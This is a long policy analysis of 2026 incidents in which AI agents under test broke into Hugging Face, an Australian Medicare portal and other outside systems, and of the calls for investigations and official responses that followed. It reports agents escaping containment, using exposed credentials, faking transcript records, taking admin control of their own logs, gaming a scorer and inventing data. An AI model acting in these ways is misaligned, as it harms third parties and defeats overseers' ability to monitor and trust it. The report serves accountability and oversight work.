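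The harm was limited. According to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, the portal holds aggregated figures, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said it contained no individual claims or medical histories. Jose and Thomas call the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government had not detected the breach and warned that the agent's activity might have affected three other health-related sites.

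OpenAI found the breach on 11 August during a review of past runs but did not tell Australia until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic had taken three days for the same step. OpenAI emailed the notice 84 days after the breach to a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

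Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, that day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, blaming OpenAI for the delay and criticising how it gave notice. Both complaints are fair, but the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. The email warned of a vulnerability and offered a briefing, yet it took days to reach anyone who could treat it as a national incident.

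The government set up a task force, which is also considering whether anyone committed a criminal offence.

### What "tens of thousands" of incidents meant

On 26 September Axios ran the headline "Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents". *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) describes these as episodes of models behaving in unexpected ways, which OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still examining. The number is real, but "security incidents" is misleading because nobody had confirmed tens of thousands of break-ins.

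Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* lists OpenAI's examples of agents that used exposed passwords to get into online services, reached parts of websites meant for internal use, or bypassed paywalls. Using someone else's password is plainly unauthorised access. Bypassing a paywall is less clearly so, and some of the other unexpected behaviour harms no outsider.

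The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. RubyGems could count as one incident or as more than 2,000 malicious packages, and the wiki as one incident or 15,000 edits. Anthropic's first three incidents took place over six runs. In its wider search, inspection reduced 9.2 million flagged transcripts to four incidents. OpenAI's count may not fall nearly as much, because its agents had reached far more sites. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and still had months of work left on about 50 petabytes of data, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The number of organisations notified is probably the more useful figure, since each is an outside party that OpenAI thought had a reason to know.

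Less serious cases kept appearing too. On 9 October Anthropic described its agents' activity on websites it did not name. According to a New York Times passage that Willison quotes, two sources said the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site. The form was open to anyone, so this looks like misuse of a service rather than a break-in.

OpenAI changed its policy on 16 September, promising to publish cases of unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between models, even where nobody was harmed, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). It released six examples that day. In one, listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without authorisation,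 failed to get the figures and made some up. Staff send such cases to the company's own senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for five weeks. There may have been a good reason to leave it out, since the tabled emails show that Australian officials were worried about the company disclosing the breach before they were ready.

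An incident on 20 September, also covered by Mediafax, was detected faster, but the response was slow. An agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Monitoring caught this within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident within days and paused training of its most capable models.

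The table below lists the cases roughly from most to least harmful. "Commercial" means that the model belongs to a line its developer offers to customers. Many of these tests take place before release, so a model marked "commercial" may have been internal-only at the time.

| Case | Harm | Model | Route to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Company's data taken and records deleted | Commercial | Developer's log review |
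| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Malware on 15 systems; one firm's database entered | Commercial | Developer's log review |
| Meta | Company's systems entered and reportedly changed | Commercial | Press report |
| RubyGems | Code run on servers; sign-ups closed for four days | Internal | Outside researchers |
| Australian portal | Non-public files read; test file written | Internal | Developer's log review, then government announcement |
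| Anthropic, research model | One company's application entered | Internal | Developer's log review |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems entered | Early version of a commercial model | Preparation for outside review |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Real website exploited | Unclear | Developer's statement |
| Google | Three companies' systems entered; no damage, according to Google | Commercial | Press inquiry |
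| UK government test | Deception of real people; brief access to one sandbox | Commercial, safeguards off | Tester's own report |
| German wiki | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | Internal | Outside researchers and press |

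## The letters asking for a federal investigation

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, 15 people working on AI policy and safety asked President Trump to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, published their letter. The nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, led the effort with Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. The next day, dozens of organisations made a similar request to Congress in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

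The two campaigns overlapped. Carson's and Steinhauser's groups also signed the letter to Congress, and J.B. Branch of Public Citizen signed the one to Trump. Both letters came before much of the evidence for and against their argument, including OpenAI's technical report and the news that its agents had attacked RubyGems and entered the Australian health portal.

### What each letter asks for

| | Letter to Trump | Letter to Congress |
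|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 individuals, mostly from AI policy and safety groups | Dozens of groups, including environmental and voting rights groups, and ten academics and other individuals |
| Investigator | The administration, with independent auditors | Congress |
| Questions | How the breach happened; whether safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate; how to prevent another | Whether developing and testing frontier models requires stronger laws and independent oversight |
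| Remedy | Executive action on transparency, evaluation before release, and oversight of risky releases | Legislation with binding safeguards |
| State law | Not mentioned | States should keep the power to respond to AI risks and adopt stronger protections |

The letter to Trump has the more useful questions, because an investigator could answer all three from logs, interviews and internal messages. The letter to Congress has no such list. But that week Public Citizen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was visiting Washington, to explain in public how the model had escaped, why the safeguards had failed and what would stop it happening again. It also called for emergency powers so that the government would not have to rely on a company to decide whether to shut down a dangerous model.

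It is unclear how independent Trump's investigation would be. The coalition's press release, MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, describes the request as one for an "independent investigation". The letter itself makes a weaker demand, asking the administration to investigate with support from auditors. The administration had just designed its own voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, so it had a stake in whether existing arrangements looked adequate. The signatories also copied in five officials, including the acting attorney general and the national cyber director, without saying which of them should lead the investigation.

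The signatories of the letter to Congress were in effect asking lawmakers not to use a federal AI law to override state law, which is known as preemption. The letter to Trump omits the subject, probably for tactical reasons. His administration had tried to persuade Congress to curtail state AI laws, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). In June, the two groups that led the letter to Trump had organised another letter, in which more than 200 state lawmakers opposed preemption, according to a summary in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*.

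Neither letter sets out its argument step by step, but both rest on roughly the same four claims:

- The event was grave, and people had seen it coming.
- The government sees little of what happens inside frontier developers.
- A company's inquiry into itself cannot serve the public interest.
- The findings of a public investigation would lead to better rules.

The letter to Trump only implies the claim about company inquiries, by asking for independent auditors.

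### How grave the event was, and who saw it coming

The break-in was grave because agents that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face gained administrative access to much of its internal infrastructure without their developer's knowledge. The damage was serious but limited, and the signatories who wrote to Congress concede that the incidents they cite ended before more significant harm occurred.

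The letter to Congress understates how long the incident lasted. It says that OpenAI failed to notice for a week and that the model was active outside its test environment for about four days. OpenAI later said that the agents were online for eleven days before an alert exposed them, and that the trouble had begun in the spring. Press accounts also got the chronology wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* said an agent was inside the company's systems for two and a half days before it carried out 17,600 hacking actions, but that figure covers the whole campaign.

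The signatories' other example is much weaker. To show that the break-in wasn't an isolated case, they cite "the GTIG cyber campaign" of 2025, in which threat actors used Anthropic's Claude models. The name looks like a slip, since GTIG is the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Anthropic called the hackers GTG-1002. The larger problem is that people ran the campaign. Anthropic attributed it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who chose the targets and had Claude do much of the work. The letter accurately says that people "used" the models, but such misuse gives Congress little evidence about whether a model will break into a company when nobody asks it to. The three model-driven intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed the day before would have been a much better example, but the letter doesn't mention them.

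"Foreseeable" could mean that people expected this kind of event, or that OpenAI should have expected this particular one. The first is easy to show. Fortune (2026) describes years of warnings from safety researchers, which others often dismissed as hypothetical or alarmist. Some security experts thought nothing would change without a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. The signatories of the letter to Trump cite the hacking ability of Claude Mythos and a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. Those examples show that models could hack and could misbehave, but they were not enough to predict the July break-in.

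In July, nobody outside OpenAI could have shown that the company should have foreseen the incident. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's August report, which described warning signs that staff had noticed in May and June. Anthropic's earliest case dated from January, but nobody knew that yet when OpenAI, and then the signatories who wrote to Congress, called the OpenAI incident "unprecedented".

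### Poor engineering or a rogue system

Several specialists objected to the story of an AI that broke free. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian blamed poor engineering rather than a rogue system. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), a law professor's essay for the website Lawfare, includes both comments. The social scientist Hannes Cools said that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed the instructions in its prompt, according to an AP report repeated by Governance Intelligence.

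The critics are right about the safeguards, since OpenAI had left its monitors off and put the agents on a shared package server. Cools goes too far on the instructions, though. OpenAI told the agents to solve hacking challenges, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told them to enter Hugging Face. At least one agent wrote that its actions were arguably unauthorised and then carried on. Weak containment let the agents out, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked another company. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist quoted by Common Dreams, stressed that "the AI itself was the attacker."

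This dispute does little to weaken the request for an investigation, because an investigator would examine what caused the break-in. The coalition that wrote to Congress largely agrees with the critics, blaming OpenAI's decisions about the model's capabilities, its objectives, the test environment and the safeguards. The criticism applies better to the letter to Trump, which describes a model that can break out "without human direction" and leaves out OpenAI's choices. If poor engineering was to blame, the case for an outside investigator is stronger, because a company has more reason to play down its own negligence than its model's abilities.

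In Klonick's reading, the apology in OpenAI's first statement also advertised models so capable that they had hacked a real company by accident, when OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public. Klonick's complaint is about "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. Klonick doesn't suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by The National (2026), said that a person who had committed the same hacking would have had lawyers write the press release, not marketing staff.

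Some of the coverage was certainly hype, since Hugging Face itself found the volume of the agents' activity more remarkable than their skill. But Klonick wrote a month before the technical report, and the conclusion that "someone left the door open" now looks too simple, because the agents took over the package server by exploiting flaws its maker hadn't known about. If anything, early coverage exaggerated the skill involved and missed how widespread the behaviour was.

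### How much the government could see

The signatories of the letter to Trump wrote that the government has "a limited view" into frontier models' capabilities, which is a fair description. The administration had some access. In June it said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary tests before release, and according to Klonick, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Officials therefore had at least some involvement with one of the two models behind the break-in. Testing tied to planned releases would probably have missed the other, a research model used only internally.

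It is also unclear how soon OpenAI told the government about the break-in. The National asked OpenAI and the Office of the National Cyber Director whether the company had told federal authorities, and neither had answered by 23 July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by then, but the press has not reported who briefed him or when. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen was still asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

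The White House's new framework may not have improved incident reporting much. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the final version contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It could still contain a confidential channel, since the administration kept the document secret. The administration showed the framework to company representatives at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph it, and some of those involved relied on memory. More than two dozen groups from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it.

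The signatories are therefore mostly right, but their claim supports a continuing duty to report better than it supports the investigation they put first. An investigation would give officials a detailed view of one incident, months after it happened. A duty to report would do more if the problem is that the government doesn't hear about such incidents. The Trump letter partly reflects this, because it asks whether reporting mechanisms were adequate and calls for subsequent rules on transparency.

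### Whether OpenAI's own inquiry was enough

Branch makes the fullest argument against leaving inquiries to companies in a Tech Policy Press essay published the same day as the letter to Trump. Branch writes that frontier developers largely decide for themselves how to test their models, how to disclose incidents, and what outside researchers and officials can learn. These companies also have the greatest commercial incentive to move quickly.

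The obvious reply to the letters in July was that OpenAI had come forward without a clear legal duty to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also promised a public technical report and a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The signatories of the letter to Trump themselves wrote that OpenAI had "diligently reported" the incident. Many people also fear that legal duties would make the next company less willing to volunteer as much.

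On 26 August, OpenAI published the report it had promised, which was franker than its critics had reason to expect. It includes embarrassing details, such as the advice in June to keep the test running. When senators asked for more in September, a spokesperson pointed to this "detailed report", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The report is reasonable evidence that a company's own inquiry can do the public some good.

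In September, Fortune (2026) listed gaps in the inquiry. OpenAI had set a narrow scope for the two reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, who had only six days at its offices and no access to the internal-only model. About 10 per cent of the logs of the agents' activity had not survived. There may be innocent explanations for all of this, but the reviewers could not insist on more. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded access to the model and ordered OpenAI to keep its logs, if the order came before they were lost.

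A company also chooses which of its incidents to investigate in public. When OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident, it had not yet told Australia about the health portal or the public about the German wiki. OpenAI was fairly quick on the Hugging Face case once it understood what had happened, but the signatories' word "diligently" seems generous as a description of its conduct over the whole summer.

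In the Washington Post's report on the letter to Trump, Carson compared the break-in to an air crash, which nobody would leave the airline to investigate. The comparison also fits because the operator holds many of the records, the victims are often outsiders, and every other company in the industry could make the same mistake. But a plane crash is hard to miss and leaves wreckage that an investigator can collect, whereas a model-driven intrusion may leave only log entries, which a company can delete or never read. A public investigator would therefore depend more on the developer's cooperation than an air-crash investigator does on the airline's, and would need to secure the records sooner. No government could conduct a full crash-style inquiry for each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted, so it would have to choose the cases that others could learn the most from.

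### Whether findings would lead to better rules

Klonick's essay contains one of the better arguments for the letters, though it reads like an attack on them. Klonick worries that lawmakers will accept OpenAI's account of an overpowerful machine and legislate for the wrong problem. Bad technology rules are hard to undo, and Klonick's example is the cookie notices that websites still show. If that is the danger, lawmakers should want to establish the facts before they write the law.

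Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a kill switch would not stop a company from disabling its own safeguards and building an insecure sandbox. Klonick's essay instead recommends mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

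In July, a kill switch would have been of little use while OpenAI didn't know that it had anything to switch off. In the incident of 20 September, monitoring caught the agent quickly but the run continued for hours, so a faster way to stop it would have helped. These two incidents at the same company point towards different rules. That is a good reason for careful fact-finding, and a reason to look beyond the Hugging Face break-in, the only one that either letter asks anyone to investigate.

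The signatories who wrote to Congress are not entirely consistent. They want an investigation to examine whether stronger laws are necessary, but they have already concluded that voluntary commitments are insufficient. They may well be right, and by September they had unexpected support from OpenAI. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that the United States needed mandatory national regulation of AI, and the company urged Congress to include testing standards, independent assessments and incident-reporting rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. If OpenAI, Public Citizen and Klonick all want a duty to report incidents, Congress hardly needs an investigation to decide whether to create one, and waiting for the findings could become an excuse for delay. An investigation would be more useful for settling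 the details, such as which logs developers must keep and whether the rules should also bind the outside firms that build and run tests.

### How Washington responded

The White House first responded, before either letter, by saying that Kratsios was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. On 4 August Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the five officials copied in on the letter to Trump, described the administration's plans at the Black Hat security conference. He wanted a flexible structure for sharing information between industry and government, and he said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Cairncross was not replying directly to the letter,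 and his remarks don't address its main request, since the government can investigate an incident without regulating anything.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, seldom agree, but both criticized the administration's restraint. In a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, both blamed the president's ties to the technology industry. Bannon describes himself as opposed to the administrative state, but he wanted "at least a rudimentary framework" for regulating AI.

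FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* observed that a Republican House and Senate might not want to open an investigation on the advice of liberal-leaning groups. The leaders of the two chambers announced no joint or special inquiry. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that on 29 September House Speaker Mike Johnson attended a White House meeting where AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

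Individual lawmakers of both parties sent OpenAI their own demands. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further and opened an investigation on 9 September through the disaster-management subcommittee he chairs, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. This is the closest thing to what the signatories who wrote to Congress had requested, but there is little sign that they caused it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hawley was responding to findings in OpenAI's own technical report and complained that the company had redacted important details. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps.

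The executive branch was also conducting an inquiry, though not the one Carson and Steinhauser had requested. On 30 September a spokesperson for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. That inquiry can't have begun in response to the letters. A person with knowledge of it told the New York Times that the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July (the story ran in The Indian Express as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*).

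The FTC's inquiry could still answer some of the letters' questions. Its likely legal basis is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* suggests that this would let the agency examine safety claims, testing, containment and incident reporting. The agency reportedly plans to demand documents and seek testimony from company executives and researchers at METR. But the inquiry is confidential and its purpose is to find violations of consumer law, so the agency may never publish an account of how the break-in happened. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also said of AI that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That description doesn't fit these cases well, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

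Trump said in late September that he would "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if necessary. By early December 2026, the White House had announced no investigation with independent auditors, and the Justice Department had announced no case over the break-ins. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July, so a criminal investigation could be under way without the public knowing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which will remove the obstacle that FedScoop described and give them the power to open the investigation their allies requested.

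## Who could investigate: outside reviewers, Congress, attorneys general or a standing board

The coalitions that wrote to Trump and to Congress wanted an investigation but said little about who was equipped to run one. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, an investigator needs the power to compel records. It also needs people who can read agents' logs and know how developers train and test models. It should be independent of the company and of any official whose policies it might criticize. It should also be required to publish its findings, or other developers will learn little from the case.

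The table shows how the American candidates do on these tests as of early December 2026. It leaves out the European Commission, which has its own powers over the same companies. The entries for skill and independence are rough judgements.

| Investigator | Power to compel records | Technical skill | Independence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | None | High | Unpaid, but there by invitation | None in law |
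| Congressional committees | Subpoena | Low, but they can hire experts | Independent of the companies; partisan | None |
| State attorneys general | Subpoena under state law | Low, but they can hire experts | Independent of the companies; mostly elected | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Strong | Moderate | Led by the president's appointees | None |
| Justice Department and FBI | Strongest | High on hacking | Led by the president's appointees | None; grand jury evidence is secret |
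| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | High on frontier models | Depends on developers' goodwill | None |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Limited | High on hacking | Part of a government department | None |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (no members) | None | High when it had members | Weak | Published its three reviews |
| National Transportation Safety Board (transport only) | Subpoena | High on transport | Strong | Yes |

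### The METR and Redwood Research review

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the only outside review of the Hugging Face break-in that the public can read. Two of its three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices in late July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

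The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The reviewers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Press reports described a review of a single week. OpenAI formally set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later.

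OpenAI gave the outside reviewers a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

METR's review changed the accepted explanation of the attack. It concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's creators estimate make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that counts as a solution. But they believed that an automated scorer would check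 their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the text the wrong way, so they looked for clues about the scorer, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the agents could simply have submitted the text. If METR is right, removing impossible tasks might do more to prevent a repeat than hiding the answers better.

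The reviewers also learned that some of the evidence was false. Agents had found a way to run one command while their transcript recorded another, and at least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes the reviewers noticed were all small, obvious tests. Agents had also gained administrator control of the systems that ran the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages but can't rule it out. Any future investigator would want logs stored where agents can't access them.

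Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the reviewers used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, Sol did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies from Sol but is not confident it would have caught them.

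The extra visits let the reviewers correct an important mistake. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts in which the word "PHASEONE" kept appearing, and for two visits the reviewers thought it was a stage of some project. On the third, they discovered that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days and published a review containing the mistake.

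OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review, apart from a general description of its scope and terms, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that mattered to the conclusions. More worryingly, METR says in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for the admission, but a reviewer that depends on developers for future invitations is in a weak position to make demands of them.

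In July, METR had itself described a much more thorough investigation than the August review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thought investigators should be able to run the models themselves and search their training data, among other things. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The review could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, which is probably what other developers most need to know.

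Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, told OpenAI in September that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as releasing the logs. He objected that the reviewers could not look into the message boards that agents had used since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both criticisms are fair, and the period after 13 July includes some of the most alarming events. His claim that agents faked records to avoid detection has weaker support. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer but never about fooling people.

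Publishing the full logs, as Casar wanted, carries risks because they contain working attack methods and possibly other people's credentials. An investigator with legal powers could read everything and publish only what was safe.

### What Congress asked for and what it got

Members of Congress sent many letters in the summer of 2026 and received few records in return. The first came from the House subcommittee on cybersecurity's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, who asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

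On 10 August, Casar and 28 other Democrats sent OpenAI a much more demanding letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). They asked for the logs and answers to 23 questions. Some questions were about events OpenAI had already described. Others went beyond the METR review, including how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted limits and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The same day, 19 members asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MeriTalk reported that Johnson's spokesman did not respond to its questions about the request.

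OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It pointed to its published accounts and the METR review, and told Casar and Representative Doris Matsui that it was building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It did not hand over the logs. Casar complained that it also had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the break-in. The question about telling the authorities would have been easy to answer and bears directly on whether the country needs a reporting duty.

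Anthropic's response to a similar letter was little better. The company withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). It had assured members of Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three incidents it had disclosed by then. In his reply, Casar (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without giving the results. A week later Anthropic published an assessment with results from several experiments, which partly addressed that complaint, but it kept the logs private.

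Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked OpenAI on 9 September whether it had refused METR and Redwood Research any information. He also noted that OpenAI had called its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "less monitorable" than earlier ones, and that safety researchers had warned that changes to its design could make similar investigations harder. The METR reviewers had learned the agents' motives largely by reading their reasoning. If later models leave less readable reasoning, an investigator with every log could still struggle to explain why an agent acted as it did.

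Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation that same day and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide records. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted that questions with a deadline are not a subpoena, and that companies often answer such letters with documents that reveal nothing. According to the article, the questions worth asking were who authorised the restart of testing in July and whom staff had told about the warning signs in May. An investigator would need internal messages and sworn testimony to answer either question.

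### What changes in January 2027

Individual members of Congress can't issue subpoenas. Only committees can, and the majority party chairs the committees, so Casar could only make requests. Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while a Senate chair usually needs a majority vote or the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. When Democrats, who wrote most of the letters, take control of both chambers in January, they will be able to subpoena what the companies withheld.

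If a company defies a congressional subpoena, either chamber can refer the company for criminal prosecution. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president has shown little willingness to confront AI companies. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. That takes time but doesn't depend on the administration, so a Senate committee is the stronger candidate to investigate a company that resists.

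Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Her immediate concern is people who use chatbots to plan attacks, so the hearing may not cover intrusions carried out by AI models.

Hassan's interest follows work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. In the spring of 2026, GAO staff got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained largely viable attack plans in under 12 hours each. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO published its findings but withheld its prompts and methods. Congress therefore has an investigator that has some technical ability and regularly publishes its findings.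 But the GAO tested services that anyone can use, so it did not need a developer's private records. To investigate an internal-only model, a committee would have to subpoena the logs and bring in specialists to read them.

Congressional committees don't have to publish a complete account, or even finish one. Their members also answer to voters, and a senator may gain more from a hearing that embarrasses a chief executive than from a careful report on package servers. A committee with good staff could still produce the fullest public account of the break-in possible under current law.

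### The attorneys general

State attorneys general already have the power to compel records, and one of them has used it. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues from other states told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* notes that all 15 are Republicans and that such a notice is the standard first step before a lawsuit. The notice doesn't yet give the states a right to see the records, but a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties if a case reaches court.

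The list was broader than the METR review. It covered earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model, staff concerns about safeguards, and everything about how OpenAI discovered the break-in. The attorneys general also asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to stop the hacking tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. Their speed was useful because this kind of evidence is easily lost. Container resets, for example, probably caused part of the gap in the transcripts METR read.

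On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to OpenAI to find out whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Consumer law fits the facts awkwardly, because the direct victims were companies and OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. A consumer case may focus more on what OpenAI told the public about safety than on why its sandbox failed. Some state proposals contain investigative powers written for frontier AI, which would suit the purpose better.

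States can also investigate together. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general served a subpoena in June on behalf of 42 states. It covered advertising and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, among other things, but not the intrusions. A coalition of that size could afford technical experts that Alabama might not be able to afford alone. However, the evidence would probably stay confidential until a lawsuit or settlement, and a company that settles usually prefers not to admit anything.

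### What federal agencies could do under current law

The Justice Department has the strongest powers. It can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, and the FBI has long experience investigating computer intrusions. Blumenthal suggested that breaking into the other firms could count as a federal crime. Intent would be hard to prove, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access computers without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Prosecutors would have a better case if internal records showed that someone knew about an intrusion and let it continue. If they found no crime, the public might never learn what the investigation uncovered, because grand jury evidence is secret.

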